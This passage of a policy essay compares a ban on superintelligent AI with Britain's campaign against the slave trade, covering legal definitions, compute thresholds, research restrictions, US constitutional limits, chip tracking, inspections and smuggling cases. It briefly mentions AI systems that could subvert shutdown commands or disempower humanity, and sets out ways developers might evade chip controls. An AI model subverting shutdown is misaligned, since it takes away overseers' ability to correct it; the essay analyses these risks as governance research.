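Both versions also cover AI that is able to disempower humanity. The MIRI draft treaty similarly defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, objects to definitions of this kind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at human level in all cognitive areas.) It argues that if the law identifies a forbidden system only by the catastrophe it causes, nobody can apply the law until the catastrophe has happened, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it." The courts that had to release empty slave ships faced a milder form of this problem,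 because a navy that missed one ship could still catch the next.

The objection is slightly too strong. Even if a system had not yet caused a catastrophe, a court could hear expert evidence that it was capable of causing one. But experts disagree about this, and a defendant in a criminal trial gets the benefit of the doubt.

Another reply is that the law could punish people for trying to build AGI. tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, accepted that "trying to write an AGI" is hard to define but questioned whether that ruled out a ban. Criminal courts already consider what a killer intended and believed when deciding whether a killing was murder. Intent would be easy to prove at the moment because, as Leahy and Alfour point out in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have publicly said that they are building superintelligence. After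 a ban, the companies would presumably stop saying so and describe the same work as something else, such as research into office software.

For this reason *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* calls for strict liability, under which a developer who creates a forbidden risk is liable regardless of intent. Product safety and export control laws already work like this. The essay predicts that an AGI ban would rely on civil fines after the event, as the European Union's AI Act does, and warns that companies would find ways to comply only on paper. The 1807 Act had the same weakness. But combining strict liability with long prison sentences would be difficult in the United States, where courts generally presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. Lawmakers might have to limit strict liability to fines and the loss of a licence, and reserve prison for people who knew what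 they were doing.

The advantage of an outcome ban is that it covers methods nobody has thought of yet. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, includes such a ban. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom, and would also provide for monitoring and restricting its precursors (the tools, techniques and equipment critical to building it). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. It is unlikely to pass because bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

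### Testing for dangerous abilities

A law could instead forbid AI systems that show particular abilities in a test. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". A laboratory can test for this ability more easily than for the ability to overthrow governments. The bill would also have the new federal agency monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

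A limit based on a system's capabilities matches people's worries better than a count of chips does. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, say they would prefer to limit training this way but do not because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. Capabilities therefore have to be tested after the model exists, and by then a thief may have copied it.

A model can also pass a test and still be dangerous. Testers may not have found the best way to draw out an ability, or another developer may add it later with some cheap post-training. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the official summary is an attempt to cover such changes, but it requires a regulator to judge what other people might do to the model. Tests during training would help, since a government could stop a run when the results became worrying. Scher and colleagues include this power for medium-sized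 runs but do not rely on it for the largest ones.

### Banning the ingredients

A government can count chips and arithmetic operations before a dangerous model exists, which makes them AI's closest equivalent to the shackles and water casks of a slave ship. The simplest ban on inputs proposed in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's freeze on construction. It defines a data centre by its buildings, equipment and server racks, all of which an inspector can see.

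Leahy and Alfour want to ban superintelligence but oppose this bill, partly because companies would have so many ways around it. They could build data centres abroad, use the many they already have, or move money and staff into improving algorithms. The essay cites one estimate that OpenAI spent around $43,000 training GPT-2, an early language model, and that a developer could now train an equivalent for about $73. The essay calls this a more than five-hundredfold gain in efficiency.

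Every rule about inputs uses something measurable as a proxy for something that can't be measured. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls the resulting mismatch "governance misspecification" and discusses compute thresholds as an example. The same problem arose in 1994, when Congress banned assault weapons by listing models and features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed enough of the listed features and went on selling very similar rifles.

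Slave-ship equipment was a good proxy for slave trading because hardly any honest merchant needed shackles. AI chips are more like the casks, since many people use them for harmless purposes. A workable rule on chips therefore needs an exemption for legitimate uses, similar to the palm-oil certificate.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues put numbers on this approach. Their treaty sorts training by size:

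| Training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the code and data in advance, gets approval and uses only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The treaty also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do a little forbidden work, but too slowly to matter much, at least with the methods of 2025.

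Some provisions are meant to prevent evasion. A developer cannot make a run look smaller by using less precise arithmetic, because the treaty counts either the actual operations or their standard-precision equivalent, whichever is higher. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them. The treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Like the equipment clause, this presumption means prosecutors don't have to prove what the developer intended or what the model would have become. It is harsher in one way, because an AI developer must get permission first, while the Spanish treaty let a shipowner give an innocent explanation afterwards. The AI treaty allows such permission for work like medical technology and self-driving cars, and some of those runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

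The draft's main limit, 10^24 FLOP, is strict enough that companies could not train new models of a kind the public already uses freely. The House bill's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. As of mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had released theirs for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall the released models, so the draft lets people run them but limits how much further training anyone may do.

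Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. They describe their figures as guesses that need further study. The buffer is shrinking while governments do nothing. The draft set the limit slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was close to the state of the art in August 2025. If methods improve threefold a year, as the drafters assume, a permitted run could have produced a model of that quality a year later.

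### Restricting research

Developers could respond to limits on compute by looking for ways to use less of it, so the treaty also restricts some research. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and work on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could do. Countries would have to forbid people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Medical, scientific and industrial applications would stay legal as long as they did not advance general capabilities.

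Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan and say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend the restriction partly because research can produce sudden jumps as well as steady gains. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A completely different approach might need far fewer chips than today's methods, in which case monitoring data centres would achieve little.

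Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would push capabilities research underground and into countries with weaker safety rules. If she is right, a government that banned research would also know less about what researchers had discovered. The treaty's monitored band partly addresses this, because inspectors would see which methods developers were using in medium-sized training runs.

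The boundary is also hard to draw. A way to train a medical model on less data may work as well for a general one, and research to make AI safer often uses the same techniques as research to make it more capable. An official who was unsure would have good reason to refuse, because a mistaken approval could be catastrophic, which is far worse than disappointing an applicant.

A government could also misuse a system for tracking researchers. The drafters concede this, but they think superintelligence in the hands of a few people is a much greater threat to freedom. Their reply depends on how likely superintelligence is without a ban, and someone who doubts that it is coming soon would see only the loss of freedom.

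The drafters' best practical argument is that the ban does not have to stop everyone. Most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation, so a government could greatly slow the field just by stopping funding and publication. This seems right for academics and most company staff. It works less well against a state that runs a secret programme, which can supply both the salary and the approval.

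The slave trade is little help in defining what a ban on frontier AI development would forbid. British officers looked for objects and people, and nobody had to forbid knowledge of how to fit out a slave ship.

### How a fixed threshold wears away

The effect of better methods on a threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose that every year developers get g times as much out of each unit of training compute. After t years, a run at the legal threshold achieves what a run g^t times larger achieves today. It matches today's frontier when threshold × g^t = frontier, which gives

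t = ln(frontier / threshold) / ln(g)

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, which is 500 times the treaty's limit. The waiting times below use that estimate as the frontier.

| Yearly progress (g) | Years for a 10^25 run | Years for a 10^24 run | Years for a 10^22 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6× | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
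| 16× | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60× | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The 10^25 column uses the House bill's threshold, and the 10^22 column shows training that the treaty would leave unmonitored. If the true frontier were ten times larger, every figure at 3× would rise by about two years.

Scher and colleagues use a figure of threefold progress, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The highest figure comes from a tentative analysis by Aaron Scher himself, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which suggests that the treaty's assumption might be much too low. The two middle rows show values between those estimates.

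Much of the gap comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what another developer has already done. It tends to be fast because the follower can copy published methods and train on the stronger model's answers. Moving the frontier forward is harder. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for this table, and followers could still learn from existing frontier models during a halt.

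There is also evidence for slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the historical gains came from changes that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. Under a threshold, developers could train only small and medium-sized new models. The fall in the cost of training GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73 over roughly seven years, also suggests slower progress. That is about 2.5× a year, and part of it came from cheaper hardware rather than better methods.

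No one has measured the rate of progress under a ban. Companies that could no longer scale up would put more talent into algorithms, as Leahy and Alfour expect, but they would also lose the large experiments that show which ideas work. AI systems that do research could also speed up progress. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much, but models have improved considerably since.

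Reaching today's frontier would not by itself be a disaster, since companies already run those models. Danger might begin at a much higher level. If it began at 100 times the effective compute of today's frontier, the wait would be about four years longer with growth of 3× a year, and about one year longer with growth of 60× a year.

If regulators lowered the threshold every year to keep up with 3× annual progress, the limit would fall from 16 chips to a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, it would have to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

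The other response is to lower g, which is the purpose of the research ban. If progress slowed to 1.5× a year, a 10^24 run would take about fifteen years to match the frontier instead of under six. The drafters think a halt might have to last for decades. To hold a 500-fold gap for thirty years, governments would have to keep progress below about 1.23× a year, and even the lowest estimate in the table is far above that. A partial research ban could make a halt last usefully longer, but a fixed threshold would remain effective for a generation only if the ban stopped most progress.

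### Speech and property in American law

In the United States, companies and researchers would challenge such a law in court, most likely on free speech and property grounds. An international treaty would not protect the law, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to the research ban than to the limit on training, because a scientist explaining a new algorithm to students is speaking, while a company running 100,000 chips is operating machinery, which governments regulate all the time. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. Scher and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop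 an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government won a temporary order but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided the question.

Disputes over encryption went somewhat better for researchers. Until 1996 the United States controlled the export of encryption software as a weapon. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected expression, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case and never issued a final one.

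Legal scholars disagree about how far the First Amendment reaches. John Robertson argued in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977) that it protects research as well as publication, because a government that forbids an experiment also prevents anyone from reporting the result, though he accepted rules against dangerous methods. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally protects AI output, largely because of the rights of the people who use and read it. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that no human is communicating through the outputs and that lawmakers therefore have more freedom to regulate AI for safety. A compute threshold could probably survive under either view, since courts allow laws that serve an important purpose and burden speech only incidentally. Judges would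 demand a much stronger justification for a ban on teaching or publishing an algorithm, because it targets the ideas themselves.

The government could avoid part of this problem by paying people instead of forbidding them to speak. After the Cold War, an American-backed international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues cite this as a model for AI researchers.

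The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner. Scher and colleagues suggest that the federal government could use this power to gather AI chips into monitored sites and compensate the owners. A simple ban on training is different, because the owners would keep their chips and lose only one use of them. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer after state prohibition had destroyed most of his brewery's value. Modern courts usually weigh how much the owner lost, which for data centre owners would be a great deal but not everything, along with what investors could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took.

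Joseph Sax, a property scholar, argued in *Takings, Private Property and Public Rights* (1971) that the government owes owners nothing when it stops them from using their property in ways that harm others. Richard Epstein, in *Takings* (1985), would require compensation for many more regulations, but he too exempts those that prevent the kind of harm neighbours could sue over. On his view, compensation for an AI ban might depend on whether a judge accepted a forecast of catastrophe as that kind of harm. Parliament drew a similar line when it compensated slave owners in 1833 but not slave traders in 1807.

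Permanent inspectors could cause a separate dispute over whether the government had taken property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) the Supreme Court held that California had done so by making farms admit union organisers, even for a few hours a day. The Court said ordinary health and safety inspections were generally acceptable, and the government already stations inspectors at nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Giving Chinese officials continuing access to an American company's data centre would be harder to describe as an ordinary inspection.

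## Finding violators at sea and in data centres

Even a well-drafted ban depends on catching the people who break it. In 1808 the Royal Navy, which was busy fighting Napoleon, assigned two ships to stop the slave trade along more than 3,000 miles of African coast, according to Forces News' *How The Royal Navy Helped Stop The Slave Trade*.

### The West Africa Squadron

From 1819 the Royal Navy kept a squadron off West Africa almost solely to catch slave ships. It usually had 10 to 15 small vessels, or slightly more, working north of the Equator, according to a webinar from History Reclaimed, a group of historians. If fifteen ships had been spread evenly, each would have had to watch 200 miles of coast, and some were always away collecting supplies or escorting captured slavers to court. In 1839 the navy extended its patrols south of the Equator (The Critic's *The Royal Navy in the front line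 against slavery*). By about 1850 the squadron had grown to some 25 vessels.

The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan assembled new archival data on the patrols for *The long campaign*, a paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). They traced how the patrols grew and how well they worked, compared the effect of enforcement at sea with that of changes in demand for captives, and examined how MPs voted on proposals to end the patrols. The patrols peaked in the late 1840s and early 1850s, when more than 14 per cent of the fleet was on anti-slavery duty. Over the campaign, the navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people.

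Naval crews sailed most captured slave ships to courts in Sierra Leone. Dysentery, fever and smallpox were common on the way, as The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* describes. Many survivors were still not fully free, because they had to serve as apprentices or soldiers.

The available figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the trade the navy stopped. Kaufmann and Pape put the trade at an average of 525,000 captives a decade between 1811 and 1850, which suggests about 2.3 million from 1811 until it ended. The navy therefore rescued around 6 per cent of these captives. It caught a larger share of the ships. If a typical slaver carried 300 to 400 people, there were 6,000 to 8,000 voyages, and the navy caught roughly one in five.

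The two shares differ because many of the captured ships were empty. The navy freed an average of 94 people per ship, far fewer than a full slaver carried. The equipment clauses let it seize a ship before the captives came aboard, which spared them that voyage, but the dealers on shore could still sell them to another captain.

Gwee and Tan judge that the patrols had a modest effect on the trade at best. The large fall came after Brazil passed its own law against the trade in 1850, when nearly 80 per cent of slaving voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. A country's own police could watch the beaches where traders landed captives and the plantations that bought them, while a foreign navy mostly had to find ships at sea.

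The patrols were cheap compared with the rest of the campaign. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that naval, legal and diplomatic work together cost 0.05 per cent of national income a year, out of a total burden of about 1.8 per cent. In the United States today, 0.05 per cent of output would be around $15 billion a year. The death toll was high. History Reclaimed gives more than 2,000 naval casualties, almost all of them deaths from tropical disease. Kaufmann and Pape's figure is higher, at about 5,000 British deaths, because they include army garrisons, inland expeditions and court officials.

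By the 1840s many politicians thought the patrols were a waste. In 1850 William Hutt, an MP who had led an inquiry into the patrols, proposed ending them, but the Commons voted him down, according to the timeline in Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. Gwee and Tan find that MPs' moral views explain these votes better than their economic interests do.

### A slave trader's odds

A one-in-five chance of losing a ship sounds like a serious deterrent, but traders could absorb it. Suppose that a voyage costs C, earns R if the ship gets through, and earns nothing if the navy captures it. If p is the chance of capture, the voyage pays on average as long as

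(1 − p) × R > C

If a slaving voyage costs 100 and brings in 200 when it succeeds, the navy has to catch more than half of all ships before the average voyage loses money. If it catches one in five, the trader still expects to take in 160 for every 100 he spends.

Catching slave ships also made the remaining voyages more profitable, because planters in Cuba and Brazil bid more for each captive when fewer arrived. If a voyage costs 100 and a successful one brings in 200, the navy has to catch half the ships to wipe out the average profit. If revenue rises to 300, it has to catch two-thirds, and at 400 it has to catch three-quarters.

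Competition among traders limits this effect. When voyages are very profitable, more traders enter and prices fall until R is close to C / (1 − p). If one ship in five is captured, the price of a captive settles about 25 per cent higher than it would without patrols. The patrols acted like a 25 per cent tax, and the trade shrank only as far as planters bought fewer people at the higher price. The model is simple, but it fits Gwee and Tan's finding of a modest effect.

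Fining captured traders as well as taking their ships helps deter them. In the first example, a fine of 100 lowers the break-even chance of capture from a half to a third. But by then foreign investors financed most voyages, and British courts could rarely reach them.

Demand for enslaved people also persisted. Martins (2026), in *Capital and Coercion*, studied households that kept holding enslaved people after the British ban had cut supply and changed prices. He thinks that for small and middling households, slaves mattered more as savings and security for loans than as labour on large estates. People have good reason to keep an asset that is hard to replace. Owners of AI chips might do the same if governments stopped production, and some might not tell inspectors how many they had.

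The same formula gives a more worrying result for AI. A government that believed superintelligence would bring it a permanent military advantage might value success at a hundred times the cost of trying, and so accept up to a 99 per cent chance of failure. No realistic inspection system could deter such a government through the risk of failure alone, so inspectors would have to find the project early enough for other states to stop it.

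An AI project is exposed for much longer than a slave ship, though. A slaver could load in hours and slip away at night, whereas building the data centre takes months and a large training run takes months more. If other countries have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the project each month, their chance of finding it within a year is about 72 per cent.

### How many hidden chips would matter

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that any discussion of verification has to begin with the size of violation people need to worry about. To calculate this, we can assume that an H100 costs $30,000 and runs continuously at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

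| Hidden H100s | Cost of chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $480,000 | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Lower-precision arithmetic would let an H100 do about 10^15 useful operations a second, which would cut the five years in the first row to two.

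How easily violators could hide depends heavily on what the ban is trying to prevent. Someone with a thousand hidden chips could exceed the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month, and a rich individual could afford that many. Training a model better than today's best takes far more chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If each chip were as fast as an H100, that would be roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the true figure is probably higher because newer chips are faster.

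That is reassuring if danger begins only well beyond the current frontier, but much less so if it could begin with a better algorithm and a few thousand chips.

### Tools for finding and checking chips

A few of the necessary tools are in daily use, while others exist only as research designs.

| Method | What it can reveal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chip factories | How many new chips exist | Practical with current technology, but no international system does it |
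| Census of existing chips | Who holds chips already sold | Many records exist, but nobody has combined them into a full count |
| Tracking new chips | Where each new chip goes | Manufacturers keep sales records, but no treaty body follows chips after sale |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | In use |
| Inspections | The number of chips at a site and their work | Practical now, but no agreement permits rivals to do it |
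| Mechanisms inside chips | A chip's location or activity | Optional location software exists, but secure controls are still designs |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Some legal protection exists, but no international body receives reports about a ban |

**Chip factories.** The supply chain has bottlenecks beyond TSMC's fabrication plants and ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to their memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92 per cent and one firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86 per cent, but both figures come from a 2021 source.

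Shipyards in almost any port could supply a slave ship, so the navy could not have stopped the trade by inspecting a few dozen buildings. By contrast, *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. If inspectors cannot account for what a known plant produces, governments could halt its production as a last resort.

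China has tried harder than any other country to build its own complete supply chain. According to Fithian, it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. If China completes the chain, the United States and its allies will lose a way to cut off its supply, but inspectors could still count chips at Chinese plants if China agreed to let them in. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises a more speculative danger, that someone invents a way to make AI chips without giant factories.

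Chips already sold are much harder to trace than new ones. Scher and colleagues propose a census to locate them, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, police work and espionage. They would also use challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a suspicious site at short notice.

Fithian thinks ordinary paperwork would expose most violators. A business that buys $10 million of computers tells the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction. This is a good argument about companies, but it is weaker for a government running a secret project, because that government also controls the tax office. Outsiders would have to compare its records with those of the foreign firms that supplied the chips. The Royal Navy faced a similar limit, and slaving to Brazil collapsed only once Brazilian officials wanted to find the slavers.

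Inspectors could track new chips by recording each chip's number at the packaging plant, following it to the buyer, and requiring the owner to report any later sale. They would also need to visit occasionally to confirm that the chips are where the records say they are. *The Closing Window* calls tracking new production considerably easier than finding chips already in circulation.

The largest data centres use so much power that they need their own substations and large cooling units, which are hard to hide. Researchers already use satellite pictures and building permits to estimate how big these data centres are. A building with 1,000 chips would be much harder to pick out, because many factories and ordinary data centres use as much electricity.

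A rival state can take satellite pictures without anyone's permission, and a frontier data centre is about as easy to see as a missile silo. But the building looks the same from above whether it is serving millions of chatbot users or training a forbidden model. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates unilateral methods like satellite imagery from bilateral ones, which need the other side's cooperation. Only bilateral methods can reliably establish what the chips inside a building are doing. This difficulty may be what two Anthropic staff, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, had in mind when they wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

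Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, read power meters and check how the machines are connected. Training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while inference usually runs on much smaller groups. Inspectors could therefore require operators to cut or slow the links between groups, which would make a large training run very difficult but still let the chips serve customers.

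AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes going further with "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, where they could read staff messages, code and records of chip use but not change anything. Its proponents say governments could start now because companies already run the monitoring systems needed. Inspectors would see things that a chip count misses, such as a company using AI to automate its own research. But each country would have to let officials from its main rival read its best companies' files, which a government may find harder to accept than a pause.

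Inspection works only at places the inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out secret data centres. The paper also considers catching forbidden research by scanning everything people ask AI models to do. That would need almost complete coverage, because running a model takes relatively few chips, and it would mean monitoring a great deal of private conversation.

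**Mechanisms inside chips.** Many of these intrusions would be unnecessary if chips could report their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would prove how much computation they had done without revealing the data. Another idea is offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops unless its owner regularly obtains a new digital licence. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) is one of a few studies of chips that could limit AI work in this way.

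The closest tool in commercial use is much simpler. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that customers could install to show roughly where their chips were. That would help a company find stolen chips, but a smuggler would not install it. A treaty needs a mechanism that keeps working even if the chips' owner is a government with its own chip engineers and years to take it apart. Manufacturers would also have to build it into new chips, and adding it to the millions already sold could be difficult or impossible. Until such chips exist, a treaty has to rely on human inspectors.

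**Whistleblowers.** A secret frontier project would need engineers, technicians, builders and suppliers, and some of them might talk. Scher and colleagues would add regular interviews with AI researchers to detect when a talented group leaves public work. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers until Hiroshima, but Soviet spies had told Moscow about it years earlier. The leak to Moscow matters more for verification, because a rival government needs to know about a secret project and the public does not. California has protected some whistleblowers at large AI developers since January 2026. That does not help a Chinese engineer, who would need asylum abroad and a way to get there.

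### The hardwired pause

Most of these tools have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same chips. In a working paper published in early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed avoiding this difficulty by changing what chips can do. They call the plan a "hardwired" pause and suggest it could last about ten years.

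Factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that such a chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. Its designers could also make it run only approved models. Existing chips would remain in service for some years, so governments would have to register nearly all of them and check that nobody was using them for training. Owners would retire the old chips as inference-only ones became plentiful.

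The most restrictive version is a chip with an approved model's parameters built into its circuits. Companies already make such chips, but demand is small because customers don't want hardware tied to a model that will be out of date within months. A pause would remove that objection, so Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article based on the report, expect it to make these chips more attractive. People could still use existing AI, which accounts for most of AI's present value to many businesses.

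A hardwired pause would also shrink the stock of training-capable chips, which other pauses allow to grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. If companies keep buying ordinary AI chips during those years, everyone can obey the agreement and still end up with far more capacity to break it. If the stock doubles every year, it is 32 times larger after five years, and a forbidden training run that would once have taken 290 days takes nine. Inspectors who need a month to notice such a run could catch it in progress at the start of the pause, but by the end it would finish before they noticed.

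How well this works depends on the design of the chip. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a flexible inference chip might still be useful for some training. Modern post-training, for example, has a model attempt huge numbers of problems and then adjusts its parameters according to the results. The attempts are inference, so a cheat could run them on inference-only chips and save a small stock of older hardware for the adjustments. Chips with the parameters built in would prevent this, because they could not run the adjusted model, but they are also the least convenient for honest users.

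Inference-only chips would not stop research either. Scientists could use a capable existing model to look for better algorithms, and a rule allowing only approved models would not prevent this unless someone also monitored how people used them.

Even after the old chips were gone, inspectors would have to monitor plants able to make advanced inference chips for as long as the pause lasted, because those plants could presumably switch back to training chips. A government that expelled the inspectors and changed production would still need months to make and install the chips, and other countries would know. They would have far less warning if the forbidden chips were already in data centres.

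Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday admit that countries might not keep to the agreement unless the census of existing chips was good enough. In Mint's version of the article, they also warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists. They would allow internationally run "scientific preserves" where researchers could train models openly for declared purposes. Those sites would need heavy guarding, since each would hold the chips that everyone else had given up.

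The hardwired pause is only a proposal, and Fithian says the tools for checking existing chips are still in development. The first few years would therefore be the riskiest, because old chips would be plentiful while inspectors were still learning their job.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls provide some evidence of how hard it is to track chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the number from press reports, online offers and trade patterns.

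Prosecutors have caught some of the traders. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone. Other cases add to that share, but smugglers very probably faced a risk well below the 50 per cent in the slave trader's example.

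A larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with an American server maker over a scheme that allegedly involved about $2.5 billion in sales. According to the indictment, servers went to China through Southeast Asia, and the defendants set up dummy machines for auditors to inspect. Dummies can fool an inspector who only counts machines, so inspectors also have to make the chips perform a calculation that a dummy could not.

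This record is evidence against the assumption that chips are easy to track because they are expensive. A capable developer could use 140,000 H100s to do 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. But export controls were much weaker than a treaty would be. Sellers did not have to report where each chip went after the first sale, the American agency in charge had few inspectors abroad, and China had no reason to help. If China had joined a treaty, it would at least have promised to search its own territory for smuggled chips. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, so a single project that wanted to use them all would have had to gather them in secret. Fithian says that China as a whole still has less computing hardware than OpenAI.

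Tighter controls would make smuggling more profitable, just as naval patrols did. If governments halted all production of chips capable of training AI, the price of an unregistered one could rise to many times $30,000, and every owner would be a possible seller. Buying back old chips at a generous price would help by giving owners a reason to declare them.

### Scattered sites and missing stock

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. In ordinary training, the chips have to share results every few seconds or less, so they sit close together on very fast links. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer before combining results. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. It showed that the method works at a small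 scale, but it is poor evidence that anyone could hide a frontier run the same way.

Someone who wanted to use 10,000 chips while staying within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 per unmonitored site would need 625 sites. Each would need premises, electricity, an internet connection and someone to fix the machines. That would be a large conspiracy, which a single technician could expose. A government could use fewer, larger sites on military land, which looks like the more serious risk.

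Barnett and colleagues list audits, compulsory reporting and espionage alongside controls on chips, and spying would matter most in a case like this. *How to Catch a GPU* is fairly optimistic about chip tracking. It accepts that chips are easier to divert when a cheat needs fewer of them, but finds no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working altogether. Confidence in tracking would instead fall gradually as clusters got smaller, which could be awkward for a treaty, since nobody would know when to say that it had failed.

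Undeclared chips are probably the hardest of these problems. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents when a halt begins. Even a census that found 99 per cent of them would miss 100,000, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in a month if a single project controlled them all. Most would more likely be broken, badly recorded or scattered among small owners, but inspectors could not be sure of that, and a suspicious government would assume the worst about its rival's share.

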